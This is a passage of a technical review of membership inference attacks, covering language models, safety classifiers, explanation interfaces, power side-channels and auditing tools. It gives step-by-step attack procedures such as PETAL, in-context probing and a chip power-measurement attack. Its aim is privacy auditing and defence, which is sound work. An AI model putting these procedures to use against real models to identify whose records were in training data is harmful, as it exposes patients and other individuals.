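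Newer attacks make the limit much less useful. With OSLO, Peng and colleagues' one-query attack, the same account could test 100 people a day. Testing 10,000 people would cost about $1 in queries with OSLO and about $32 with DHAttack.

These attacks require the attacker to train shadow models. An attacker who was prepared to run LiRA on the scores already has the data and computing power for that, so hiding the scores adds little work. Hiding them is a bigger obstacle for someone who would otherwise have compared a single score with a threshold.

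Query limits help most with data such as hospital records, where the newer attacks are harder to carry out. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the noise attack on the Texas data would take 100 days per record. An attacker may still learn something useful from fewer queries, as in the CIFAR-10 attacks that used a few shifted images.

No practical limit stops the gap attack, because it needs only the query an ordinary customer would send. The provider can weaken it only by narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy or by deliberately returning some wrong labels.

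## What do language model interfaces reveal?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Each prediction is a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. The generated token therefore corresponds to the hard label, and the probabilities for all possible next tokens correspond to the probability vector. Services that reveal these probabilities usually return their logarithms, called log-probabilities.

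The match between text and labels is exact under greedy decoding, where the model always returns its most likely token. If the model instead draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability, an attacker can repeat a prompt and count how often each token comes next. A token with a probability of 20% will come next in about 200 of 1,000 answers, with a standard deviation of about 13. An attacker who can make enough queries can therefore estimate the probabilities from text alone.

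### Access to log-probabilities

To test a document, the attacker needs the probability of each token in that document, not of tokens the model would generate. Anyone who runs an open model can compute these directly. Published accounts disagree about what commercial services return. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, December 2025) says that Gemini and Grok return log-probabilities for each token, while OpenAI and Anthropic return only text. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, February 2025) says that OpenAI may return values for the top few tokens. Neither paper establishes what a particular model returns today, so an auditor has to check the provider's documentation for that model.

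A list of the few most likely next tokens and their probabilities leaves out unlikely tokens, which matter most to some attacks. The attacker can send the document's first word, then its first two words, and so on, and look up the real next token in each list. If the token is missing, the attacker learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed.

### A test on token probabilities

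The simplest score-based test applies the loss threshold used on ordinary classifiers. Suppose a model gives the five tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01. The average of their natural logarithms is −1.45, so the average loss is 1.45. Its exponential, 4.25, is the text's *perplexity*. A low perplexity suggests that the text was in the training data.

A test called Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, often the bottom 20%. In this example that is one token, at −4.6. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probability under the model, and training on the text raises the probability of even those words.

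### Estimating probabilities from text

He et al. tested three attacks on the open language model Pythia-6.9B. The attacks alter the prompt, much as label-only attacks on ordinary classifiers alter the input. On WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts, none had an AUC above 0.51. On MIMIR, a collection with seven kinds of text, none averaged more than 0.55, although one reached 0.78 on computer code. Changing one word of a prompt can change the next token whether or not the model trained on the text. Models also train on most texts only once or a few times during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so there is little difference in robustness between texts they trained on and texts they didn't.

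Their own attack, PETAL, estimates the missing probabilities:

1. Choose an open model as a surrogate. They used GPT-2 xl.
2. Give the surrogate the text before each token of the document and let it generate one token. Record how close in meaning this is to the real token, and the log-probability of the real token.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts log-probability from similarity.
4. Ask the target model for one token after each of the same prefixes. Measure the similarities and convert them with the line.
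5. Average the estimates to get an approximate perplexity, and call the document a member if it is low.

If the real word is "physician" and the model writes "doctor", the model probably gave "physician" a fairly high probability too. Within a document, the similarity between the model's token and the real one had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real token's log-probability. The attacker requests only one token at a time because the text after a wrong token would diverge from the document. A 128-token document takes about 127 queries and roughly 8,000 input tokens in total. He et al. put the cost at $0.003 with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct for a reduced version that sends about a quarter as much input.

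PETAL fits a new line for each document, and a least-squares line always passes through the average point. Its estimate of the target's average log-probability is therefore

surrogate's average log-probability + slope × (target's average similarity − surrogate's average similarity).

With a slope of 3.7, a surrogate average of −3.0, and similarities of 0.55 for the target and 0.45 for the surrogate, the estimate is −2.63. The surrogate average doesn't depend on the target, so a document to which the surrogate assigns high probability will look like a member even if the target's answers reveal nothing.

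The table shows results for Pythia-6.9B on both collections, with the figures for MIMIR averaged over its seven kinds of text.

| Attack | AUC, WikiMIA | Caught at 1% FPR, WikiMIA | AUC, MIMIR | Caught at 1% FPR, MIMIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, from log-probabilities | 0.64 | 6.2% | 0.70 | 16.9% |
| Min-K%, from log-probabilities | 0.66 | 8.8% | 0.64 | 8.3% |
| PETAL, from text | 0.64 | 4.9% | 0.67 | 14.4% |
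| Best attack with altered prompts, from text | 0.51 | 1.0% | 0.55 | 6.2% |

PETAL's results on MIMIR varied widely around the average, with an AUC of 0.87 on computer code and 0.85 on mathematics exercises, but 0.58 on scientific papers and 0.54 on general web pages. He and colleagues conclude that pretrained models face an equal privacy threat when they return only text, but that would follow only if the attacks were detecting membership.

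### Why many reported successes are doubtful

Researchers who test a model that someone else pretrained can't ensure that members and non-members come from the same population, as the membership game requires. They start with texts known to be in the model's training data, then look for similar texts that aren't. WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia texts from before 2017, and its non-members date from after 2023. Anyone can tell many of the non-members from the members by looking for mentions of recent events.

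*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested classifiers that read the documents but never query a model. These classifiers separated members from non-members better than the published attacks did, even on datasets designed to remove differences between the two groups.

He et al. acknowledge the problem with WikiMIA but argue that telling members from later texts has practical uses. But an auditor who can see a document's date doesn't need the model to make that distinction. The mismatch also undermines the comparison between outputs, because PETAL and perplexity could both reach 0.64 by measuring which documents are easy to predict.

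Their results suggest that this happened. One of their other attacks subtracts the target's perplexity from that of GPT-2 xl, whose training data excluded Wikipedia. On WikiMIA, its AUC was 0.50 for Pythia and between 0.40 and 0.45 for three other models. One would expect values below 0.5 if the members were also easier for GPT-2 xl to predict. On MIMIR, which draws members and non-members from one collection, the same attack had an average AUC of 0.62, so more of the signal there probably comes from the target. PETAL's AUCs of 0.67 on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 0.61 on Gemini 1.5 Flash are weak evidence of leakage, because those tests also divided the texts by date.

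A better control is to run the same attack on a model that was trained on none of the test data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models of tabular data and counts only accuracy above the control's as evidence of membership. For PETAL, this would be a stricter check than a classifier based on word counts, which can miss differences in how predictable the texts are.

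Members and non-members can also differ in ways other than date. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) warn in *G-Drift MIA* that many attacks on model outputs do little better than chance when the two groups match. But they test an attack that uses the model's weights on non-members that include questions paired with false answers. An attack could separate these from members by telling true statements from false ones.

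### Results on matched data

In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. They rejected a candidate non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in that data. They then chose members with the same total length as the non-members, similar word frequencies and, where available, similar dates and quality. A classifier using only word counts had an average AUC of 0.50.

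For each stage, the table shows the highest average AUC reached by any attack that uses no labelled training examples. The last column averages the eight more effective attacks, excluding three sets of curated mathematics problems.

| Training stage | Best attack | Eight attacks, without curated mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Mid-training, on selected high-quality data | 0.78 | 0.61 |
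| Post-training, on instructions and preferences | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The eight attacks averaged 0.86 on the mathematics problems themselves, so the differences between stages come mostly from the kind of data. Repetition doesn't explain them, since one of the most detectable sets appeared in training only 1.25 times on average.

The best attack across all stages, with an AUC of 0.68, was one of the simplest. It adjusts perplexity for how much a standard compression program shrinks the text, so that repetitive documents aren't mistaken for members. Two attacks that prompt the model instead of using its likelihoods averaged an AUC of 0.49. The benchmark doesn't include PETAL, so it doesn't show how well that attack works on matched data.

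Even these numbers may be slightly too high. The filter removes non-members made of common phrases but keeps members that share just as many phrases with other training documents. The remaining non-members could therefore be harder to predict, and word counts might not show it.

When Shi and colleagues chose members at random instead of matching them, the AUC on mathematical web pages rose by 0.29 for plain perplexity and fell by 0.31 for the compression-adjusted version. A mismatched benchmark can therefore make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

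### Fine-tuned models

Companies often fine-tune a pretrained model on a smaller, private dataset, such as medical conversations. The model usually trains on these records more than once, and attacks on them work much better. On a Llama model that another developer had fine-tuned for medical questions, He and colleagues report an AUC of 0.87 for PETAL and 0.86 for perplexity. At a false positive rate of 1%, PETAL identified 20.7% of members and perplexity identified 19.2%.

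Lu and colleagues developed a stronger test for fine-tuned models, based on how much the model still has to learn from a record. When they trained a model further on both groups, its average loss fell by 0.368 on non-members but only 0.125 on members. An outsider can't retrain the model, so their attack, in-context probing, puts a hint in the prompt instead:

1. Take a question and its answer, and compute the answer's total log-probability given the question.
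2. Make several hints, for example copies of the answer with random tokens hidden. Hiding about 30–70% of them worked best.
3. Put each hint before the question and compute the answer's log-probability again.
4. Take the largest improvement. If it is small, call the record a member.

The text-only variant replaces the log-probabilities with PETAL's estimates. Lu and colleagues tested both variants on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on each dataset for two passes. Members and non-members came from random splits of the same data, and a word-count classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

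| Attack | Output used | AUC, medical conversations | AUC, medical instructions | AUC, news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Log-probabilities | 0.770 | 0.907 | 0.929 |
| In-context probing | Log-probabilities | 0.942 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| PETAL | Text | 0.735 | 0.776 | 0.902 |
| In-context probing | Text | 0.914 | 0.781 | 0.935 |

Hiding log-probabilities barely weakened probing on the conversations and news summaries, but it lowered the AUC by 0.18 on the medical instructions. On the medical instructions, even a plain loss threshold did much better than both text-only attacks. The published comparison for text gives only AUCs, so it doesn't show how many members an attacker could identify at a low false positive rate. With log-probabilities, probing identified between 17% and 52% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

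The text-only version also needs many more queries. With five hints and a 100-token answer, an attacker would need one query per token for the original prompt and for each of the five longer prompts, or about 600 in total.

### Has the model seen a particular person?

Someone worried about privacy may care more about whether a model learned about them than about whether it saw one particular document. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) test this from generated text alone. Their prompt gives a person's name with a list of related names and other details, then asks who that person is. The attacker sends the prompt 14 times, with the details in a different order each time, measures how similar the answers are in meaning, and gives the similarities to a classifier. Consistent answers suggest that the model has seen the person.

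On OpenLLaMA-7B, an open model, this method had an AUC of 0.97 for people, and a related method reached 0.89 for organisations. PETAL, applied to texts about the same people, had an AUC of 0.80. At a false positive rate of 1%, reordering the details caught at most 31% of the people, while a version using different subsets of them caught up to 73%. The test had 200 non-members, so that rate allows at most two false positives.

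These results may reflect the clues more than what the model memorised. Each real person's 20 clues came from their Wikipedia page. Zhu and Yang made each non-member by joining halves of two people's names and took the clues from 20 unrelated pages. A model with no training data about the real person could still give consistent answers by summarising clues that fit together. Answers from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, often described the non-members' clues as a random assortment. A fairer test would use equally coherent clues for people absent from the training data, or put the same questions to a model whose training data excluded the real people.

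### Safety classifiers

Language model services also use classifiers to flag harmful requests or users in distress, and training these may require real conversations about self-harm. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such classifiers reveal their training data. A diagram in the paper shows an attacker who observes decisions, but in the formal set-up the attacker receives the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", which the main attacks need.

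The attacker first uses a separate classifier to select conversations whose correct label is hard to predict. For each one, the attacker takes the log-probability that the target gives the correct label and subtracts the log-probability that a reference classifier gives it. A large difference suggests that the target learned the conversation during training. Members and non-members came from random splits of the same data, so the test avoids the mismatch between the two groups that affects pretraining benchmarks.

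On a classifier for users who may need emotional support, the attack identified 19% of the members among the selected hard cases, at a false positive rate of 5%. That is 3.5 times the rate without the selection step, which was barely better than guessing. The 19% does not apply to the training data as a whole. If one in ten of the selected cases is a member, only about 30% of the cases the attacker labels as members are correct.

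A user of a real service may learn only whether it refused to continue. The attacker can't calculate the difference in log-probabilities from that decision, but can still use it for a gap attack. A classifier tends to mislabel the selected conversations if it hasn't trained on them, so a correct label is better evidence of membership than it would be for an easy conversation. Suppose the target labels 70% of selected members and 40% of selected non-members correctly. The gap attack would then be right 65% of the time, but it would wrongly label 40% of the non-members as members. Hughes and colleagues' main experiments don't measure this, so they don't show how much protection a flagged-or-not answer gives.

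Hiding the probabilities doesn't protect a classifier with public weights, such as Meta's Llama Guard, because anyone can run the model and read the probabilities. For hosted classifiers, Hughes and colleagues tested adding random noise to the logits. Moderate noise lowered the attack's AUC by two to five percentage points and accuracy by less than one point. If the noise is fresh for each answer, an attacker could average it away by repeating the query.

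## Which outputs should a privacy test attack?

A successful membership attack proves that a model leaks, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because it covers only one output, one statistic and one number of queries. In the earlier linear examples, a tester could miss a serious leak by attacking only the labels, or by using the wrong statistic on the scores.

Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, distinguish between ruling out a model's release, which a test can justify, and declaring the model safe, which it cannot.

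### A test procedure

An owner can test a model before release in five steps:

1. List everything a user can obtain for a record. This includes labels, probabilities, decision scores, explanations and error messages, and anything a user can measure while the model runs.
2. Attack the most detailed output at full precision. If neither of two outputs can be calculated from the other, attack both.
3. Repeat the test on the output that users will actually receive, with attacks designed for that output and a realistic number of queries.
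4. Compare the results. If a label-only attack catches more members than a score-based attack, the score-based attack is too weak, since anyone with the scores can work out the labels.
5. Report the share of members caught at a low false positive rate, with the number of non-members tested and a measure of uncertainty.

The owner has the training data, so the test can also include a strong adversary, which few outsiders could match. If the attack in step 2 succeeds and the one in step 3 fails, only the restricted interface protects the members, and a better attack on that interface could expose them. If both attacks fail, the evidence of safety is stronger, but it covers only the attacks tried.

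### How certain is the result?

Measuring a low false positive rate accurately requires a large test set. One false accusation among 1,000 non-members gives an estimated rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%.

The number of members caught is also uncertain. Suppose an attack flags five of 1,000 members and one of 1,000 non-members. Someone who picked six records at random would do at least as well 11% of the time, even though the attack appears to catch members at five times the rate of guessing. With ten members and one non-member, that chance falls to 0.6%. Preen and Smith recommend this kind of significance test, but the formula in their 2025 version lets the number of flagged records vary within the sum. For the first example, it gives −0.78, which can't be a probability. Fixing the number of flagged records avoids the problem.

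A test can also overstate the risk. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that testers usually train all their shadow models on random parts of one dataset. Because the training sets overlap, the models' outputs vary less than they would with fresh data, and members look easier to separate from non-members than they are. If each model trains on half the dataset, the variance is about half what it would be with fresh data. By their formula, a true AUC of 0.60 is then measured as 0.64, and 0.70 as 0.77.

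The simple correction is to divide the variance by the share of the dataset that each model leaves out. This can overcorrect, because some variation comes from random seeds and doesn't shrink when training sets overlap. On census data, it made the AUC too low when each model used a large share of the records. A second version estimates the two sources of variation separately by training models on different shares of the data, and was usually closer to the true value.

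Testers also tend to pool the scores of many records and apply one threshold. The average false positive rate may then be 1% even though the rate is much higher for some non-members and almost zero for others. Jälkö and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each record's score, using the mean and standard deviation of its scores from models that didn't train on it. Pooling without rescaling overstated the average share of members caught. With rescaling, the result from 64 shadow models nearly matched a reference calculation with 4,096.

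### Which outputs does test software attack?

A tester who picks an attack from a software library also picks an output. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.inference.membership_inference* module, part of an open-source Python library, offers three:

| Attack | What it needs from the model | When it calls a record a member |
|---|---|---|
| Learned black-box attack | Probabilities, logits or losses | A classifier trained on known members and non-members says so |
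| Gap attack | One label | The label is correct |
| Decision-boundary attack | Many labels | The distance to the boundary exceeds a threshold |

The learned attack uses the model's predictions as returned, which may be probabilities or logits, so the tester should record which. The label-only attacks have an option named `probabilities`, but it sets the format of the attack's own output and doesn't give the attack access to the model's probabilities.

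The tester can set the boundary attack's threshold to the value that gives the highest accuracy on known members and non-members, or derive it from random inputs, as Li and Zhang did. Neither method aims for a low false positive rate, though the tester can also set the threshold by hand. The module's documentation doesn't list a likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), so a model that passes all three tests may still expose some records to one.

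SACRO-ML includes LiRA. SACRO-ML's developers built it for secure facilities where researchers analyse confidential data, such as health records, and staff check every result before it leaves. Version 2.0.1, from September 2026, supports most scikit-learn and PyTorch classifiers. Some of its attacks need only a file of predicted probabilities, so they also work on models written in other languages. The file should keep full precision, because rounding to four decimals would hide the leak in the saturated linear model.

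A script in SACRO-ML's *Scikit-learn Examples* runs three tests on one saved model: LiRA with 100 shadow models, a "worst-case" attack and a check of the model's structure. The worst-case attack trains a classifier on the target model's probabilities for some known members and non-members, then tests it on the rest. An ordinary attacker has no such list of members and non-members, and according to the guide *Worst Case Attack*, the scenario isn't meant to be realistic.

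It isn't an upper limit on the risk either. According to SACRO-ML's *Worst Case Attack*, the attack by default sorts each record's probabilities by size and leaves out whether the prediction was correct. Suppose a model is equally confident about every record but correctly labels all members and only 70% of non-members. The default attack would find nothing, while the gap attack would be right 65% of the time. A tester can change one setting to include whether each prediction was correct.

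The structural check doesn't attack the model at all. It adapts rules that statistical offices apply to published tables and regressions, which Preen and Smith translate for classifiers:

- The number of training records should exceed the number of adjustable values in the model by at least ten.
- Each record should share its output with enough other training records. A decision tree with a leaf that contains only two patients fails, because its output for that leaf describes just those two.
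- No class should get a probability below k/n for any record, where n is the number of training records and k is the smallest group the facility allows.

The last rule is strict. The iris data has 150 records, so with k = 10 the limit is 6.7%. The classifier in the first section fails on its first flower, where it gives the two other species probabilities of 1.8% and almost zero. Preen and Smith accept that the rule may seem excessive.

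Preen and Smith compared such checks with LiRA on tree-based models. Models that failed the checks were usually vulnerable, but many vulnerable models passed. The checks take little computation, so they are useful for rejecting models before running a computationally intensive attack. Preen and Smith also found that the riskiest training settings were similar across datasets and that risk didn't rise with accuracy, so a researcher can often avoid those settings without losing performance.

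### What does giving out a model file expose?

Researchers in a secure facility may want to take a trained model out, for example so that others can reproduce their results. Anyone who has the model file can call every method it supports, at full precision and without a query limit. A logistic regression that its owner used only to predict labels still has `predict_proba` and `decision_function`. A support vector machine contains some of its training records. With a neural network, the holder can compute the gradients that attacks such as ImpMIA need.

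Once other people have the model file, defences outside the model, such as rounding or MemGuard, don't protect it. Noise added during training still does, because it is already in the parameters. The owner also can't recall the file if someone publishes a stronger attack later. For a model whose file will be shared, the test in step 2 is therefore the one that matters, and it has to include attacks on the parameters.

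A model's intended use doesn't change what the file can reveal. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) warns that a membership signal from a model intended for analysing tissue images could still reveal a patient's diagnosis. The paper argues that EU data protection law makes the provider responsible for reducing that risk, and that a company offering the model through an online interface shares the responsibility if its system exposes usable signals.

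### Power consumption

Some devices run a model without showing its output to anyone. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, published in October 2026, Sanjaya and Mishra inferred membership from the electricity that a chip used while it classified an image. The attacker needs physical access to the device, an identical device to practise on, the design of the network, similar data and the image's true class. The attack has four steps:

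1. Train four shadow models and load them onto the practice device.
2. Run members and non-members through each one and record the power consumption. Average five measurements per image to reduce noise.
3. Keep the last part of each recording, compress it to 50 numbers, and train a classifier for each class to separate members from non-members.
4. Measure the target device in the same way and apply the classifier.

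The end of the recording is the most useful part because that is when the chip compares the final scores to choose a label. On one model, that comparison alone gave an AUC of 0.87, and including the two preceding operations raised it to 0.91.

Sanjaya and Mishra trained fully connected and convolutional networks on 2,000 images each. The table compares the power attack on one of their two chips with a learned attack on probabilities and a label-only attack modelled on DHAttack.

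| Network and images | AUC: probabilities | AUC: labels | AUC: power | Caught at 1% FPR: probabilities | Caught at 1% FPR: labels | Caught at 1% FPR: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Fully connected, clothing | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 2.7% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 16.4% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
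| Fully connected, CINIC-10 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 39.3% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| Convolutional, digits | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Convolutional, clothing | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 3.0% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 7.8% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| Convolutional, CINIC-10 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 8.8% | 13.2% | 4.1% |

The attack on probabilities has a higher AUC than the label-only attack on all eight models, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the label-only attack identifies more members on six of them. This is probably because the label-only attack compared each image with 256 reference models, while the attack on probabilities used four shadow models and no comparison for individual images. A tester who ran only the attack on probabilities would have underestimated the leak on those six models at that false positive rate.

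The power attack also looks weaker at low false positive rates. Across both chips, it had a higher AUC than the label-only attack in 11 of 16 comparisons, but it caught a larger share of members at a 1% false positive rate in only three.

The highest AUC came from an extremely overfitted network, which classified 93.9% of its training images and 19.0% of new ones correctly. At those accuracies, a gap attack would be right 87% of the time, compared with 83% for the power attack. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only correctly classified images, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.69. Power measurements therefore matter most when a device hides its label, and are a smaller threat to a well-trained model.

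### Explanations

Some services return an explanation with each label, and laws in the US and the EU require reasons for certain automated decisions. *XposedMIA*, from November 2026, uses these explanations to estimate a record's distance from the decision boundary with a single request.

One common tool, LIME, queries the model on thousands of altered copies of a record and fits a simple linear model f to the answers. The attacker receives its weights e and computes

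distance = |f(x) − 0.5| / ‖e‖,

which is the formula for distance in a linear classifier. Other tools return a *counterfactual*, a similar record that would have received a different label. A rejected loan applicant might learn that an income £3,000 higher would have led to approval. The attacker just measures how far the counterfactual is from the original. In both cases the service does the searching that a label-only attacker would need many queries for.

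The attacker also needs some records whose membership they know, to choose a threshold and to find out whether members have larger or smaller distances than non-members. With counterfactuals, 20 to 30 members and as many non-members were enough. The table shows accuracy on balanced sets.

| Attack | Purchases | Locations | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap attack, label only | 69.2% | 66.1% | 65.2% |
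| LIME | 85.0% | 71.0% | 64.0% |
| Counterfactuals from NICE | 84.8% | 74.0% | 62.7% |
| Counterfactuals from Wachter's method | 92.1% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Counterfactuals from Growing Spheres | 95.0% | 80.2% | 82.0% |

All three counterfactual attacks did about as well as guessing on census records. On CIFAR-10 images, attack accuracy was 72% with one explanation tool and 84% with another. *XposedMIA* reports accuracy and AUC but no results at low false positive rates, so it doesn't show how many people an attacker could confidently identify as members.

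The LIME result also shows the risk of relying on one statistic. An earlier attack based on how much LIME's weights varied within an explanation did no better than guessing on purchase data. *XposedMIA* found the leak by using the weights to calculate a distance.

Even a missing explanation can indicate membership. Growing Spheres found no counterfactual within its search limit for 11.3% of members in the purchase data, but for only 1.1% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, about 91% of the records without an explanation are members.

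Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found no type of explanation that is always unsafe. For example, one counterfactual attack identified 5.1% of members at a false positive rate of 1% on credit data but was close to guessing in several other settings. They recommend comparing each attacker with one that has the same query budget but no explanations. The gap attack in the table is close to that baseline, and the best counterfactuals add 14 to 26 percentage points over it.

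Switching explanations off may not be enough, because an attacker can sometimes build an explanation from the model's ordinary predictions or get a report the service produced for someone else.

### Do these attacks threaten anyone in practice?

Leakage in a test doesn't always mean that a real attacker could harm someone. A critical review by Jebreel and colleagues examined 13 well-known attacks across 61 attack-dataset combinations. Besides requiring that membership disclose something sensitive, they set four conditions for an effective attack.

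| Condition | How many met it |
|---|---|
| Gap between training and test accuracy of at most ten points | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| Test accuracy within 5% of the best published model | 12 of 50 |
| Precision of at least 95% when one in ten candidates is a member | 16 of 61 |
| Low or moderate computing cost | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. The paper concludes that membership attacks are a weak threat in practice, and that model owners shouldn't sacrifice accuracy to prevent them unless the training data could clearly disclose something sensitive.

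The first two rows are a strong criticism of the research, since most published success rates come from models that no careful company would deploy. They show that researchers rarely tested good models, but they don't show that the attacks fail on such models. The retest of LiRA is better evidence for that, because the attack identified far fewer training members when the models were less overfitted.

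The condition on computation is less convincing because it classes any attack that trains two or more extra models as computationally demanding, whatever their size. Training 100 small classifiers on a hospital table might take minutes on a laptop. The 13 attacks all use probabilities or losses, so the review provides little information about attacks that use labels, power measurements or explanations.

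Knolle, Menten and colleagues found in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026) that average figures can severely underestimate the risk to individual patients. Attackers could reliably identify more patients when the model was larger. Patients from groups with few records in the data, for instance because of their race, insurance or disease, were more exposed. Earlier studies of medical models had found attacks no better than chance because they looked only at the average patient, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

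In an earlier experiment that Jälkö and colleagues cite, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% identified 4% of members on average, but it identified the most exposed record in 99.9% of the models trained on it. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the same model, because most members may be practically safe while a few are almost certain to be identified.

The Technical University of Munich, where Knolle works, reports that the researchers want developers to assess the risk to each patient before releasing a model, and also mentions access controls and differential privacy as safeguards (TUM, 2026). Assessing each patient's risk well takes a lot of computation, because measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% for a single patient requires thousands of models trained without that patient's record. Calculating an AUC for each patient takes fewer models, but it can miss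 a leak that occurs in only a small share of training runs.
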